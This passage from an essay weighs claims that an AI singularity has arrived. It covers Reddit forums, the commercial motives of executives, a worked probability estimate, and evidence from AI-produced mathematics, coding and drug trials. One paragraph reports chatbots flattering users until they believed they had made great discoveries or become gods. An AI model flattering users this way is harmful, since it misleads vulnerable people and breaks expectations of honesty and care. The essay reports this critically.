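Researchers had avoided the word "singularity", but it had kept a large popular following. The Reddit forum r/singularity had well under half a million members when ChatGPT appeared in November 2022 and more than three million by 2025. Most of that growth came before Altman's essay, so the executives were taking up an idea that was already popular, although OpenAI's products had probably done a lot to make it so.

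As r/singularity grew, it attracted more people who feared AI or thought its makers were exaggerating. Some enthusiasts preferred r/accelerate, a smaller forum that excludes people who want to slow technology down. Members of the two forums disagree less about whether a singularity is coming than about whether to hurry towards it and how much to tolerate people who oppose hurrying. Yudkowsky's views in 2000 differed from his views a few years later in roughly the same way.

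In June 2025 the news site 404 Media reported that moderators of the Reddit forum r/accelerate had banned more than a hundred users whose conversations with chatbots had convinced them that they had made an incredible discovery, or had created or become a god. The moderators blamed chatbots that flatter their users. The forum's optimism is poor evidence about AI because its rules exclude many of the people who would disagree.

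### Commercial motives and faster research

Almost everyone who announced the singularity stood to gain from it. Musk spoke while xAI was raising money, and Hassabis spoke at the end of a product launch. When Clark addressed the IMF, Anthropic was preparing to sell shares to the public at a reported valuation of around $1.5 trillion. *Forbes* had estimated Clark's fortune at $15.5 billion. Investors were also putting hundreds of millions of dollars into start-ups that promised self-improving AI.

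An announcement is still evidence when the speaker has a motive to exaggerate, but it is weaker evidence. Suppose company leaders had an 80 per cent chance of announcing a singularity if one were happening and a 60 per cent chance if not. An announcement would then raise the odds of a singularity by a third, so an outsider who had put the probability at 30 per cent should raise it to about 36 per cent.

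Money does not explain everything Clark and Altman said. Clark left journalism in 2016, when AI was far less profitable, after telling a colleague that AI was more important than anything else. The limits Altman called for in December could slow his own company, though limits that applied to every company would also slow its rivals. These are reasons to think both men were sincere, but not evidence that they were right.

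Research results, especially in mathematics, are stronger evidence than the announcements. In October 2026 OpenAI released 722 papers, written by an unreleased model, on more than 370 open problems. Kahn found some mathematicians grieving for their profession and others expecting to spend months or years working out what the proofs mean. Clark also cited AI's solutions to the Navier–Stokes problem and the Jacobian conjecture. Walsh and Brooks had not expected AI to do research at the limit of human knowledge so soon. The results also closely fit Clark's definition, since people in the field cannot keep up.

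Mathematics may be a special case, however, because a computer can check a proof as soon as it is written. Hassabis said at MIT that fields with checkable answers would advance first and that the physical sciences would still need experiments. Even in AI research, the figures are harder to interpret. Clark said that Anthropic's researchers now produce almost ten times as much code as in the company's first four years. If writing code used to take a third of a researcher's time and now takes a tenth as long, the whole job goes only about 43 per cent faster. The gain could be larger if faster coding lets researchers try ideas they would once have skipped, but the amount of code is not enough to tell whether that has happened.

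Medicine is at the slower end of the range. In September 2026 Insilico Medicine gave rentosertib, a drug it had created with generative AI for a progressive lung disease, to the first patient in a new trial. The trial is to enrol 320 patients and run for 52 weeks. A better AI model would not shorten the year doctors need to see whether the patients improve.
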